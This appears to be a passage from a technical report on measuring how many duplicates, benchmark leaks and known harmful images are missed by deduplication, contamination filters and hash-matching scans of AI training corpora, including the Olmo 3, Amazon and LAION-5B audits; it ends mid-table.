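A second class for the template pages would mostly fix the estimate, but the model would provide little information about how often those pages lose their match, because one neighbour more or less is hard to detect among 20. The auditor would therefore have to assume that blocking keeps the same share of matches in both classes. On the real web, template groups range from a few pages to millions, so two classes would not be enough.

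The model works only if the average number of chance neighbours stays small as the corpus grows. Among a billion unrelated pages with the similarity of 0.1 assumed earlier, a page would have about 0.3 chance neighbours with 26 bands of 11. With 16 bands of 4, it would have about 1.6 million, so gaining or losing one match would be undetectable.

The equations assume that whether the search finds a pair depends only on the two documents in it. Ordinary MinHash LSH meets this condition because, once the hash functions are fixed, the two texts alone determine whether they share a band. A program violates it if it skips large buckets or deletes a document after finding one copy. A search that returns the ten nearest documents, as many embedding searches do, violates it completely. Every document then has ten neighbours and none has zero, so the equations give a missed share of zero however many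 matches the search lost.

### Extensions to incomplete coverage

Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2021), in *Measuring the undercoverage of two data sources with a nearly perfect coverage*, adapt the model to lists that leave some people out. They mainly aim to estimate coverage, and $p$ is a lower bound on it because $p$ equals coverage times recall. An auditor who knows the coverage can instead divide $p$ by it to get recall, but small errors in coverage can greatly change the estimated missed share. If $p$ is 0.94 and coverage is between 95% and 100%, the missed share could be anything from 1% to 6%.

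If the coverage is unknown, they estimate it by applying two linkage rules and fitting the model to each rule separately and to the pairs that satisfy both. If the rules find matches independently, coverage is

$$c = \frac{p_1\, p_2}{p_{12}}$$

where $p_{12}$ is the fitted value for pairs that satisfy both rules. This is the two-search capture-recapture formula in another form, and it needs the same independence.

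Their simulation shows what happens without it. Two lists each covered 95% of a million invented people, and both rules considered only pairs that had passed the same blocking step, which kept 97.1% of the matches. The coverage estimate averaged about 92% because neither rule could find the matches that blocking had dropped, so the formula treated those people as absent from the list. An auditor who used this coverage to calculate blocking recall would get nearly 100% instead of 97.1%.

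*Models of linkage error* relaxes the independence assumption. It counts each record's neighbours separately for every combination of agreements, such as "same surname, different birth day", and models the counts together. With three comparisons, the model allows any two to be related among true matches but sets the three-way interaction to zero, as in the log-linear models in the previous section.

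In a simulation with 90% coverage, the linkage rule missed the 0.4% of matches that did not agree exactly on any of the three comparisons. The simple model's estimate of coverage was too low by almost the same amount, while the joint model's was too low by 0.09%. Adding a weak three-way interaction made little difference. The rule missed far fewer matches here than an auditor should expect on web text, and the simulated errors followed a pattern that the model could represent.

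### Extensions to duplicates and successive passes

The problem is different when an auditor searches a corpus against itself, because most documents may have no duplicate and some have many. *A new model for the automated identification of duplicate records* (Dasylva and Goussanou, 2022) covers the case where each person has at most two records. If another person has two similar records, both may be neighbours by chance, so the model adds a second Poisson count for such pairs. The fitted $p$ is now the recall times the share of records that have a duplicate.

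They tested this on simulated census data, fitting the model separately for rare and common surnames. When 2% of people had a duplicate record, the average error in $p$ was under 1% for the two rarest groups of surnames but 28% for the most common. When 10% of people had a duplicate, the error for the most common surnames fell to about 1%. They leave groups of three or more records to future work, so the method can't yet be used on most large web corpora.

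Auditors may still be able to use the fitted $p$ to compare two searches of the same file. The file's share of duplicates is the same in both, so dividing one $p$ by the other cancels that share and gives the ratio of the recalls. If one LSH setting gives $p = 0.06$ and another gives 0.08, the first finds three-quarters as many matches as the second, although the recall of each remains unknown. The comparison is valid only if the model fits both searches.

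Another extension covers linkage in successive passes, where each pass uses only the records that earlier passes left unlinked. Dasylva and Goussanou (2025), in *Evaluating the Accuracy when Linking Records in Waves*, simulated two such passes on populations of 100,000 and 200,000. Their published errors imply a true recall of about 67%, but the simple model estimated about 72% and 77%. A version that models each pass's rule separately gave estimates that were too low by 2% and 4% of the true value. Deleting documents between passes of a deduplication pipeline also makes each pass depend on earlier ones, so an auditor should apply the simple model only to a single pass over the full corpus.

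### A proposal: a collection that entered the corpus once

The method might also work for a collection that is known to appear exactly once in the corpus. Suppose a developer added a library's 10,000 digitised pamphlets to a corpus, and the auditor has a separate scan of each pamphlet. Each of the auditor's scans then has one match in the corpus, and the two differ because of real scanning errors.

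If the corpus still records which pamphlet each document came from, the auditor should check how many matches became candidates, which is an ordinary reference-set test and needs no model. The neighbour method is useful if those identifiers are gone or the developer won't let outsiders see the text. In the second case, the developer could run the search and share only the number of candidates for each pamphlet.

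The audit would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a collection that is unlikely to appear elsewhere on the web, and remove items that the library catalogued twice.
2. Strip title pages and notices that many items share.
3. Run the auditor's copies through the blocking under test, against the whole corpus, and count the candidates for each.
4. Fit the model with several numbers of classes, and report the range of estimates.
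5. Ask the developer how many of the items later filters removed, and divide $p$ by the share that remained.

Suppose the search returns 11,500 candidate pairs and 1,240 pamphlets have no neighbours. The one-class equations give a missed share of 17%. If filters had removed 2% of the pamphlets, $p$ would rise from 0.829 to 0.846 and the missed share would fall to 15%.

The result would describe only scanned pamphlets. For news stories or product pages, planted copies are a better option.

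### Software

The function `est_block_error` in the R package *blocking* fits the original model. It needs only the list of neighbour counts, the size of the register and the number of classes. If the auditor supplies a range for the number of classes, the function chooses from it by the Akaike criterion. The option `equal_p = TRUE` makes the model assume that blocking keeps the same share of matches in every class. With that option and two classes, the function estimates that blocking missed 2.99% of the matches among the job applicants.

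The function picks random starting values unless the auditor supplies them, so it is worth running several times to check that the answer is stable. It also assumes complete coverage, so the auditor has to correct for any gaps by hand. The March 2026 release changed the function, so an audit report should state the package version.

The package's own blocking is a poor source of counts for this function. The method described in *blocking* (Beręsewicz and Struzik, 2026) uses approximate nearest-neighbour search and graph algorithms. With this kind of search, whether two records become a candidate pair can depend on which other records are close to them, which violates the model's assumptions. Counts from a fixed rule, such as agreement on at least one MinHash band, fit the model better.

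## What contamination checks and memorization controls miss

Developers who check training data for leaked benchmark items, or remove repeated text to limit memorization, usually report how many copies they found but rarely what share of all the copies this was. When researchers have measured this share, it has ranged from nearly all to under 1%, depending mostly on what they counted as a copy.

### N-gram matching as blocking

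An n-gram is a run of $n$ tokens, a kind of shingle. Most contamination checks use n-grams to choose which pairs to examine more closely. Ettinger and colleagues describe decon, a program that takes n-grams from a training document at regular intervals and looks each one up in an index of the benchmarks' n-grams. A hit makes the document and the benchmark item a candidate pair. The program then extends the match along the document, stops matching an item after 11 misses, and scores the overlap.

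Some of the loss comes from the interval. A copied stretch of $\ell$ tokens contains $\ell - n + 1$ n-grams, so if the program tests one n-gram every $m$ tokens, it tests at least one of them with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell - n + 1}{m}\right)$$

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, applies this reasoning to decon with 8-grams. At the default interval of 10 tokens, decon is certain to detect a copied stretch only if it is at least 17 tokens long, and 7.61% of the benchmark entries were shorter than that. The shortest had 10 tokens, so decon would have only a 3 in 10 chance of detecting a word-for-word copy. The developers reduced the interval to 3, which ensured that decon would detect a word-for-word copy of any entry.

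That calculation covers only exact copies. If an editor changes every eighth token, no 8-gram matches the original, so the copy never becomes a candidate even though it keeps 87.5% of the original tokens.

Verification can be stricter still. A 60-token question has 53 8-grams, and changing two tokens that are well apart and away from the ends breaks 16 of them. If all n-grams have equal weight, the question scores 0.70. Even with the answer intact, decon's default weights give the whole item $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \approx 0.77$, which is below the K2 Team's cut-off of 0.85. In *K2-Horizon*, 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, which may be because lightly edited copies are rare in that corpus or because the scan rejected them.

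Indexing the whole corpus removes the blocking loss. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that can look up any string in a web-scale corpus. Its contamination test takes the 50-character substring starting at each word of a benchmark item and calculates the share of these substrings that occur in the corpus. An item counts as "dirty" if the share is at least 80% and "clean" if it is below 20%. An item would still count as clean if the corpus contained only a thorough paraphrase of it.

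A check also misses contamination in any data it isn't run on. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a case where the developers checked most of their training sources against their logic test but skipped one because they assumed it was used only for evaluation. When they did check it, 175 of the 450 test items shared a 13-gram with the training pool. Estimating the program's recall would not have revealed this overlap, because the program had not been run on that source.

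### Searching Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates

A semantic duplicate is equivalent in content to another item but shares little of its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for semantic duplicates of benchmark items in Olmo 3's training data. They count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

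The researchers searched a 1% random sample of the two pretraining collections and all of the three datasets that the Olmo team used to turn the base model into an assistant, roughly 350 million pieces of text in total. They compared this text with four benchmarks, and most of the semantic duplicates they found were of problems in two of them, MBPP and CodeForces. The MBPP test set they used has 257 simple Python tasks, and CodeForces has 468 competitive programming problems.

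The search had three steps:

1. A neural network turned every benchmark item and every piece of training text into an embedding, and the program calculated the cosine similarity of each pair.
2. For each benchmark item and each of the five datasets, the researchers kept the most similar 0.1% of texts. From these they took either the top 100 or a random 100.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each pair was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs it accepted.

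Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate among its top 100 matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Search depth mattered a great deal for CodeForces, where only 28.4% of problems had a duplicate as their closest match.

Some of these pairs look much more like leaks than others. In one, the MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the duplicate is a short function in another programming language that uses the same formula. In another, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any substring of a binary string. Its duplicate is a different problem, finding the largest sum of any run of numbers in a list, but the same algorithm solves both.

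Spiesberger and colleagues call their prevalence figures lower bounds because they searched only a 1% sample of the pretraining data, ignored everything outside the top 0.1%, and checked at most 100 texts per item in each dataset. A problem with 50 duplicates in the full pretraining data would have only about a 40% chance of having any in the sample.

The judge also missed duplicates. The researchers checked its answers against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task, but where the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. The CodeForces figure comes from only 23 pairs, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%.

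False acceptances, by contrast, inflate the estimates, so these are not strictly "lower bounds". On MBPP, the first judge accepted 5% of the pairs that people had labelled as unrelated. At that rate, comparing a task with 100 unrelated texts would produce five false duplicates on average, so almost every task would appear to have at least one even if none existed. The 100% figure for MBPP therefore depends on how well the second model removed these errors. The CodeForces figure is more reliable because the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs there.

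### The share that standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed.

| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared 50-character string | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
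| MinHash at 0.8 plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Two methods designed for code | not run | 0.20–0.21% |
| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, the best single method removed 75 (6.5%), and all the methods together removed 125.

Each percentage is a recall, measured on a reference set that another search supplied. If $D$ is the set of duplicates that the embedding search found and $F$ is the set of pairs a filter removes, the table gives

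$$\frac{|F \cap D|}{|D|}$$

The filter's recall over all duplicates could be higher or lower. $D$ excludes duplicates that the embedding search missed, such as a problem buried in a long page, and the filter may perform differently on those.

The reference set also lacks the copies that the Olmo team had already deleted, because the researchers searched only the released data. Those copies were the ones that n-gram filters find most easily. If the team had deleted another 500 CodeForces pairs beforehand, the combined filters' recall on the raw data would be 625 out of 1,650, or 38%, instead of 11%. The published figures describe what the filters would catch on a second pass. They are a good guide to what remains in the released data, but they probably understate how well the filters perform on new data.

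False duplicates in $D$ would also make the filters look worse than they are, because a filter that correctly keeps an unrelated text would be counted as missing a duplicate. This matters more for MBPP than for CodeForces.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found that one of the assistant-training datasets contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team had reported a score on that benchmark and has since fixed the error. An n-gram filter is best at finding exact copies, so the team must have missed these because of which data or benchmarks the check covered, or how they applied it.

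### What semantic duplicates do to benchmark scores

Low recall matters only if the missed duplicates do harm. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. Their most realistic experiment used MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries. They had found no duplicates of it in the data they searched. They wrote four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and mixed these 500 texts into 9,500 ordinary training examples. Other runs used 10,000 ordinary examples or 500 exact copies. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

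| Model | Half of the benchmark | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Duplicated | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Held out | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Duplicated | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Held out | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Duplicated | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Held out | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the training data and by 13 to 17 points on the duplicated half. Exact copies raised accuracy on the duplicated half far more in the two Qwen models, which learned nearly every answer.

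Singh and colleagues measure contamination by subtracting the score on the clean items from the score on the whole benchmark. For the contaminated Olmo model, that would be 65.9% minus 62.4%, or 3.5 points. But its score on the whole benchmark was about 14 points higher than that of the model trained without duplicates. The measure misses most of this gain because contamination also raised the score on the held-out "clean" items.

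The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so simple that ordinary code contains many equivalents. CodeForces problems had only a few equivalents each. The models also saw every duplicate ten times. For Olmo, the contaminated and clean runs were indistinguishable on held-out items after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the clean model getting worse.

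The effect also varies between benchmarks. With heavier training on duplicates alone, MuSR accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 7 points on held-out tasks and by 12 points on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, which looks more like learning to program than like a leak. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings never gave a comparable gain, so topic similarity does not explain the results.

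### Whether filters should be judged on semantic duplicates

A developer could fairly object that n-gram filters are meant to find only copied text, so an 11% recall on semantic duplicates is not evidence that the filter is faulty. Of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs, 63% have the same algorithm but a different problem statement. By this argument, a model trained on one problem from such a pair has practised a similar problem but has not seen the test problem itself.

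The objection holds for most but not all of the pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort the CodeForces pairs by type, and it classed 15.3%, or about 176, as near-verbatim restatements. All the filters combined removed 125 pairs. Even if all of those were near-verbatim restatements, the filters found at most 71% of the type they are supposed to find, and the best single filter found at most 43%. If same-language paraphrases are counted too, the target grows to about 290 pairs, and the combined recall is at most 43%.

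Some developers treat paraphrases as contamination. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a check that first looks for exact and 8-gram matches, then retrieves training texts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.95 with a benchmark item. Such checks are still unusual. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine reports on well-known models, and every method named in those reports compares wording. The Gemini 2.5 report mentions a semantic check but gives no details.

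These filters are defensible, but people often draw conclusions from them that the evidence doesn't support. Auditors who use a 13-gram filter can accurately say "we removed documents sharing 13-grams with these benchmarks." But if they call the remaining data free of contamination, they are also making a claim about paraphrases, translations and restated problems, for which the filter provides almost no evidence. An auditor should give the recall for each type of duplicate and let readers decide whether a shared algorithm counts as contamination.

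### Reading a low or zero count

The number of copies that a check finds is the true number multiplied by the check's recall, plus any false matches. If a scan reports $n$ documents with precision $P$ and recall $R$, then

$$\text{true count} = \frac{nP}{R}, \qquad \text{missed} = nP\,\frac{1-R}{R}$$

Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, used decon to scan about 62 million web documents for items from nine benchmarks. They found and removed 243 documents, about four in a million, and describe the result as "contamination-free inputs". They don't report the scan's recall. If all 243 documents were contaminated, the true count would be 243 divided by that recall.

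| Recall over documents | Contaminated documents before removal | Left in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 270 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 486 | 243 |
| 0.1 | 2,430 | 2,187 |

The scan reports the same 243 documents in the first and last rows, but the amount of contamination left behind differs by a factor of 81. Both rows could describe the same scan, because its recall might be 0.9 for near-exact copies and 0.1 for everything that a careful reader would call a copy.

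The result also looks small because it is expressed as a share of the corpus, four documents in a million. The effect on a benchmark score depends on the share of benchmark items found in the corpus. The 243 documents overlapped with 517 items, 322 of them from MMLU, a broad knowledge test with about 14,000 test questions. If all 322 were test questions, the scan found copies of 2.3% of the test.

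If a corpus contains $N$ copies and a search has an independent chance $R$ of finding each, the search misses all of them with probability $(1-R)^N$. When a search finds no matches, setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on $N$. At a recall of 0.9, zero matches rule out two or more copies, but at 0.1 there could still be as many as 28. At the 0.57% recall that the combined filters achieved on MBPP, the bound is 524. If the search cannot find a certain type of copy, zero matches put no limit on how many of them the corpus contains.

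In *INFUSER*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) report finding no near-duplicates, and they qualify that result more carefully than most. They used an Olmo 3 model as a starting point for their own training method and checked whether it had already seen their material. They compared 12,260 textbook excerpts and 800 development questions, which guide the training, with about 2.15 million examples from Olmo's training data. No pair reached 0.8 in Jaccard similarity or containment on 13-word shingles. They note that this test is insensitive to paraphrases, and that a looser search with 5-word shingles found only two excerpts that shared some stock phrasing with the training data.

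The choice of containment measure leaves a larger gap than paraphrase does. As the paper describes it, containment is the share of the training example that occurs in the question, not the share of the question that occurs in the example. A 100-word question, including its answer choices, has 88 shingles. A training example that repeats it exactly and adds a 200-word solution has 288, so both measures equal 88/288, or 0.31. Both the search and the looser version would miss this copy. Finding no matches is therefore good evidence that no training example consists almost entirely of a development question, but weak evidence that the questions were absent, because examples of this kind usually include a worked answer.

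*K2-Horizon* is more informative because it lists the matches for each benchmark as well as warning about paraphrased and translated items. Four of the 27 benchmark entries had no matches, including GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) and both parts of a 2025 mathematics competition. There may be no copies to find, but for mathematical questions, text extraction may also have damaged the formulas and broken up the shared 8-grams.

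The warning matters more for this corpus than for ordinary web text. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 training data are synthetic, and the public web collections the team added are largely rephrasings, translations and generated question-answer pairs. A pipeline that rewrites web pages will also rewrite any benchmark items they contain, and the scan cannot detect the rewritten versions. *MultiSynt/MT* avoided part of this problem by removing benchmark items from the English source documents before translating them. When a developer controls the rewriting, checking the text beforehand is much easier than detecting rewritten copies afterwards.

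### How much near-copies add to memorization

*Merlin* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing exact repeats cut word-for-word reproduction about tenfold. The remaining near-copies still contribute to memorization. *Merlin* summarises the result of Shilov and colleagues as each near-copy contributing about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy, but the contribution varies with the type of edit. The figures given earlier ranged from 0.13 for some paraphrases to 0.65 for copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced.

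An auditor can use such weights to express near-copies as a number of exact copies. The passages that Shilov and colleagues examined in SlimPajama each had about 1,000 exact copies and 4,000 near-copies. With a weight of 0.6, and assuming that the effects simply add up, that is equivalent to

$$1{,}000 + 0.6 \times 4{,}000 = 3{,}400$$

exact copies. A search that deleted every exact copy and nothing else would have perfect recall by its own definition, and would leave 71% of the exposure in place.

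Near-copies are also very unevenly spread. In an earlier version of their work, Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 repeated passages from the Pile, an older public training corpus. About a tenth of them had more near-copies within a distance of four than exact copies. To save computing time, they searched only passages that were themselves repeated exactly, so the true numbers of near-copies are higher.

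The retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much a model can still learn from the leftover copies. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model had completed 151,598 passages. After exact deletion, its successor could still complete about 40% of them, or roughly 60,000.

The researchers picked a few of these passages at random and searched the original data for texts within 20 edits of each. Every passage had near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed, but the sample was too small to show what share of the 40% these near-duplicates explain.

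The stricter filter that reduced completions to about 1% deleted any 50-token window that shared a 5-gram with a target passage. It must also delete a lot of unrelated text, since a 5-gram can be an ordinary phrase. It is useful for an experiment or a short list of sensitive passages, but hard to justify for a whole corpus.

### Why the number of surviving copies matters

Memorization depends on how often a passage occurs in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) tested passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times, grouped by number of copies, with 1,000 passages in each group. The share that a model could reproduce rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models did reproduce some passages with only a few copies, but rarely.

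Average recall does not show how the surviving copies are distributed. Suppose a developer wants to delete 1,000 private passages that each occur 100 times, and tries two searches.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | 90 copies of every passage | Every copy of 900 passages, no copies of the other 100 |
| Recall over copies | 90% | 90% |
| Passages with 10 copies left | 1,000 | 0 |
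| Passages with 100 copies left | 0 | 100 |

Which result is worse depends on whether the developer is more concerned about how many passages can be extracted or how often the model outputs them, and a recall of 90% measures neither. If the chance that a passage can be extracted rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in copies, starting from zero at one copy, then search A leaves about 100 extractable passages and search B leaves 20. But other research, mentioned earlier, found that models regenerated passages with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as passages with one. If the same ratio holds between 10 and 100 copies, the passages that search B missed will appear in the model's output 100 times as often in total as those that search A missed.

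A search with high recall can also leave many copies of one passage, as in the earlier sharding example, where 32 of 1,000 copies survived.

A single surviving copy of a benchmark item may be enough to inflate a model's score. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) describes a test set with 16 sentences whose German translations also occurred in the training data. The researchers removed every document the test sentences came from (28.4% of the training data) and retrained the model. Half of the 16 translations remained because other inscriptions used the same formulas. The model's score for overlap with the correct translation fell only from 77.9 to 73.3 on these sentences, compared with about 40 on clean sentences.

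### Estimating the distribution of surviving copies

Anyone auditing memorization should therefore estimate how many passages still have 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies after deduplication. The design below uses a random sample to do this. It is based on standard sampling theory and the arithmetic of text matching, not on a published audit.

1. Choose $n$ random starting positions in the cleaned corpus, and take the 100 tokens that follow each one.
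2. Put every 9-token run from these passages in an index, read through the whole corpus once, and examine every place where one of the runs occurs.
3. Count the copies of each passage that differ in at most 10 tokens, including the passage itself and counting overlapping hits once. Call this number $k_i$.

Matching 9-token runs guarantees a complete count. If ten of a passage's 100 tokens change, the other 90 form at most 11 unchanged runs, so at least one run has nine or more tokens. The count doesn't use the deduplication program, so it includes copies that the program's blocking missed.

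As with sampled documents, each passage needs a weight of $1/k_i$. If the corpus has $L$ possible starting positions, the estimated number of different passages with at least $t$ surviving copies is

$$\hat C_t = \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i:\,k_i \ge t}\frac{1}{k_i}$$

The table shows a possible result for a corpus with a billion positions and a sample of 10,000. Each sampled passage stands for 100,000 positions.

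| Surviving copies | Sampled passages | Positions in the corpus | Different passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 900 million | 900 million |
| 2 | 600 | 60 million | 30 million |
| 10 | 300 | 30 million | 3 million |
| 100 | 90 | 9 million | 90,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 million | 1,000 |

After deduplication, about 91,000 passages in this corpus still have 100 copies or more, and these are the passages a model is most likely to memorize. The average of 1.07 copies per passage makes deduplication look more complete than it was.

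The last row's estimate comes from ten sampled passages, so its 95% interval runs from about 480 to 1,840 passages. Neighbouring positions in one repeated text count as separate passages. To count repeated texts instead, an auditor can merge passages that always occur together. With near-copies, two members of a group may have slightly different counts, so the number of groups is approximate.

A sample can also miss the most repeated passages if there are only a few of them. If none of the 10,000 sampled passages had 1,000 copies, then by the rule of three, the corpus could still contain up to 300 such passages. The auditor can first use a program to list every passage that occurs very often word for word, without sampling, and treat those passages as a separate stratum. Each one then needs its own count of near-copies, since these may outnumber the exact copies.

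To measure the effect of deduplication, the auditor can instead sample passages from the raw corpus and count each passage's copies before and after deduplication. These counts show whether the search failed on a few large groups or missed a few copies in every group, and they give the recall for each group size. They also help to locate the fault. Large groups that survive intact suggest a limit on bucket size, while groups that shrink to about one copy per shard suggest that each shard was deduplicated separately.

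## What searches for known harmful content miss

A search for known harmful images works from a list, like a benchmark scan, but the auditor usually can't look at the results. Most US institutions are not allowed to view child sexual abuse images, even to check a match, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). Auditors therefore rely on child-protection organisations to share hashes of confirmed images.

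### Exact hashes, perceptual hashes and the list

Looking up exact hashes, such as MD5, is fast and produces almost no false matches, but it finds only perfect copies.

A perceptual hash describes what an image looks like, so it changes little when someone alters the image slightly. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, reduces an image to 256 bits. The distance between two images is the number of bits in which their hashes differ. Unrelated images should differ in about 128 bits, and PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a confident match (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*). PhotoDNA, the tool child-protection organisations use most, works on the same principle with a longer hash, but Microsoft has not published its threshold.

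Comparing billions of images with millions of listed hashes requires blocking, but blocking need not lose any matches. The band guarantee described earlier for scanned paragraphs also applies here. If a program splits each PDQ hash into 8 bands of 32 bits, two hashes that differ in at most 30 bits must have at least one band that differs in at most 3. Looking up every band value within 3 bits therefore finds every pair within the 30-bit threshold. If the bits were random, this lookup would still discard about 99.999% of unrelated pairs. Recall then depends on how many true copies lie beyond the threshold.

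An image that is on no list is a separate loss. Terre des Hommes' *Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* distinguishes "known" material, which an authority has confirmed, from "new" or "unknown" material. If the list covers a share $L$ of the harmful images in a corpus, counting copies, and the search finds a share $R$ of the copies of listed images, then

$$\text{share of harmful images found} = L \times R$$

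If 60% of the harmful images are near-duplicates of known ones ($L = 0.6$) and the search finds 95% of those ($R = 0.95$), it finds 57% of all the harmful images. A perfect search would find 60%. The recall of near-duplicate search is $R$ alone, and no test of the search can measure $L$.

Finding unlisted images requires a classifier, a program that judges what an image shows. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) reports 90.17% accuracy for its best classifier on images from an online reporting tool. Accuracy counts both missed harmful images and wrongly flagged harmless ones, so this figure is not a recall. The classifier would also be hard to use on a web corpus, because even a 10% rate of wrongly flagging harmless images would mean 100 million false flags per billion harmless images.

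Official definitions of recall can blur the two losses. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), which concern intimate images shared without consent, define recall as the share of the "target content" analysed that the technology detects, where target content is whatever the technology is designed to identify. For hash matching, that could mean all such images or only copies of listed ones. The two readings could give very different recall, so an auditor should state which one applies.

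### Amazon's scan of its training data

Amazon scanned billions of items from the public web before training its AI models. Its transparency report for 2025 says that it removed 1,098,047 images and videos as possible child sexual abuse material and reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse. Human reviewers later judged 99.60% of them to be false positives and confirmed 4,376. The scan's precision was therefore

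$$\frac{4{,}376}{1{,}098{,}047} \approx 0.40\%$$

or about one correct report in 251. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671.

Accounts from January 2026 predate these figures. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn took all 380,000 of Amazon's reports from the first half of 2025 to be known abuse material, relying on a Bloomberg investigation published the same day. An update on 30 January added Amazon's explanation that it had used an "over-inclusive threshold" and expected many false positives. If the first half of 2025 was typical of the whole year, using the original count as a measure of abuse material in training data overstates the amount about 250 times.

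A search can return many false positives and still miss most of the copies it was meant to find. Loosening the threshold can only add reports, so recall is at least as high as it would have been at a stricter threshold, but it could still be low. The scan's precision would be 0.40% whether it found 95% of the copies of listed items and missed about 230, or found 10% and missed about 39,000.

When matches are this rare, precision can be low even if the threshold isn't very loose. If Amazon scanned 2 billion items, it wrongly flagged about one in 1,800.

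In a test on harmless photographs, a looser threshold added little recall. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, ran PhotoDNA on 202,599 pictures of celebrities' faces, among which they had identified at least 4,629 duplicates or near-identical images. Microsoft keeps PhotoDNA's threshold secret, so they used two values from earlier research.

| Distance threshold | Correct matches | False matches | Missed |
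|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3,506 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 3,800 | 32 | 17.8% |

The looser threshold produced 32 times as many false matches but raised recall only from about 76% to 82%. An auditor can't apply these rates to Amazon's scan, which covered different material and used an unknown threshold.

Neither Amazon's transparency report nor its April letter to Senator Charles Grassley (Amazon, 2026), which gives the same figures, contains an estimate of recall or of missed items. In the letter, Amazon says it has introduced further filters to reduce false positives. Those filters could also discard true matches, which Amazon could check by running them on the 4,376 confirmed items. If the filters kept every one, the upper bound from the rule of three on the share of such items they discard would be about 0.07%. This test would not measure what the original scan missed.

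Amazon could also use the confirmed items to judge whether the original scan's threshold excluded many others. It would count the confirmed items by their distance from the listed image. If almost none lay near the threshold, there would probably be few just beyond it. If the count were still high at the threshold, the scan probably missed many more.

### Two audits of LAION-5B

The Stanford audit mentioned at the start of this report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), combined PhotoDNA, exact hashes, nearest-neighbour search and classifiers because no single method could cover all of LAION-5B. The dataset contains links rather than images, so PhotoDNA's online service had to fetch each image. Thiel recalled a default limit of about five queries per second in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix,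 2023). At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken about 37 years.

Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. This step, a form of blocking, kept abuse images with low scores from reaching PhotoDNA. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may legally view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then searched the dataset's embeddings for images similar to the confirmed matches, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.

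MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives figures for one segment of the dataset. The first pass found 27 PhotoDNA matches. A search for their nearest neighbours returned 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. If all 88 were in the segment that the first pass covered, that pass found at most 27 of 115 matching links, or 23%. If some were in other parts of the dataset, the first pass did not cover them, and its recall could have been higher.

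The 88 links led to only 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in this dataset. The auditor should therefore search for further copies of each confirmed image.

The searches covered different gaps.

| Search | What it added | What it could not find |
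|---|---|---|
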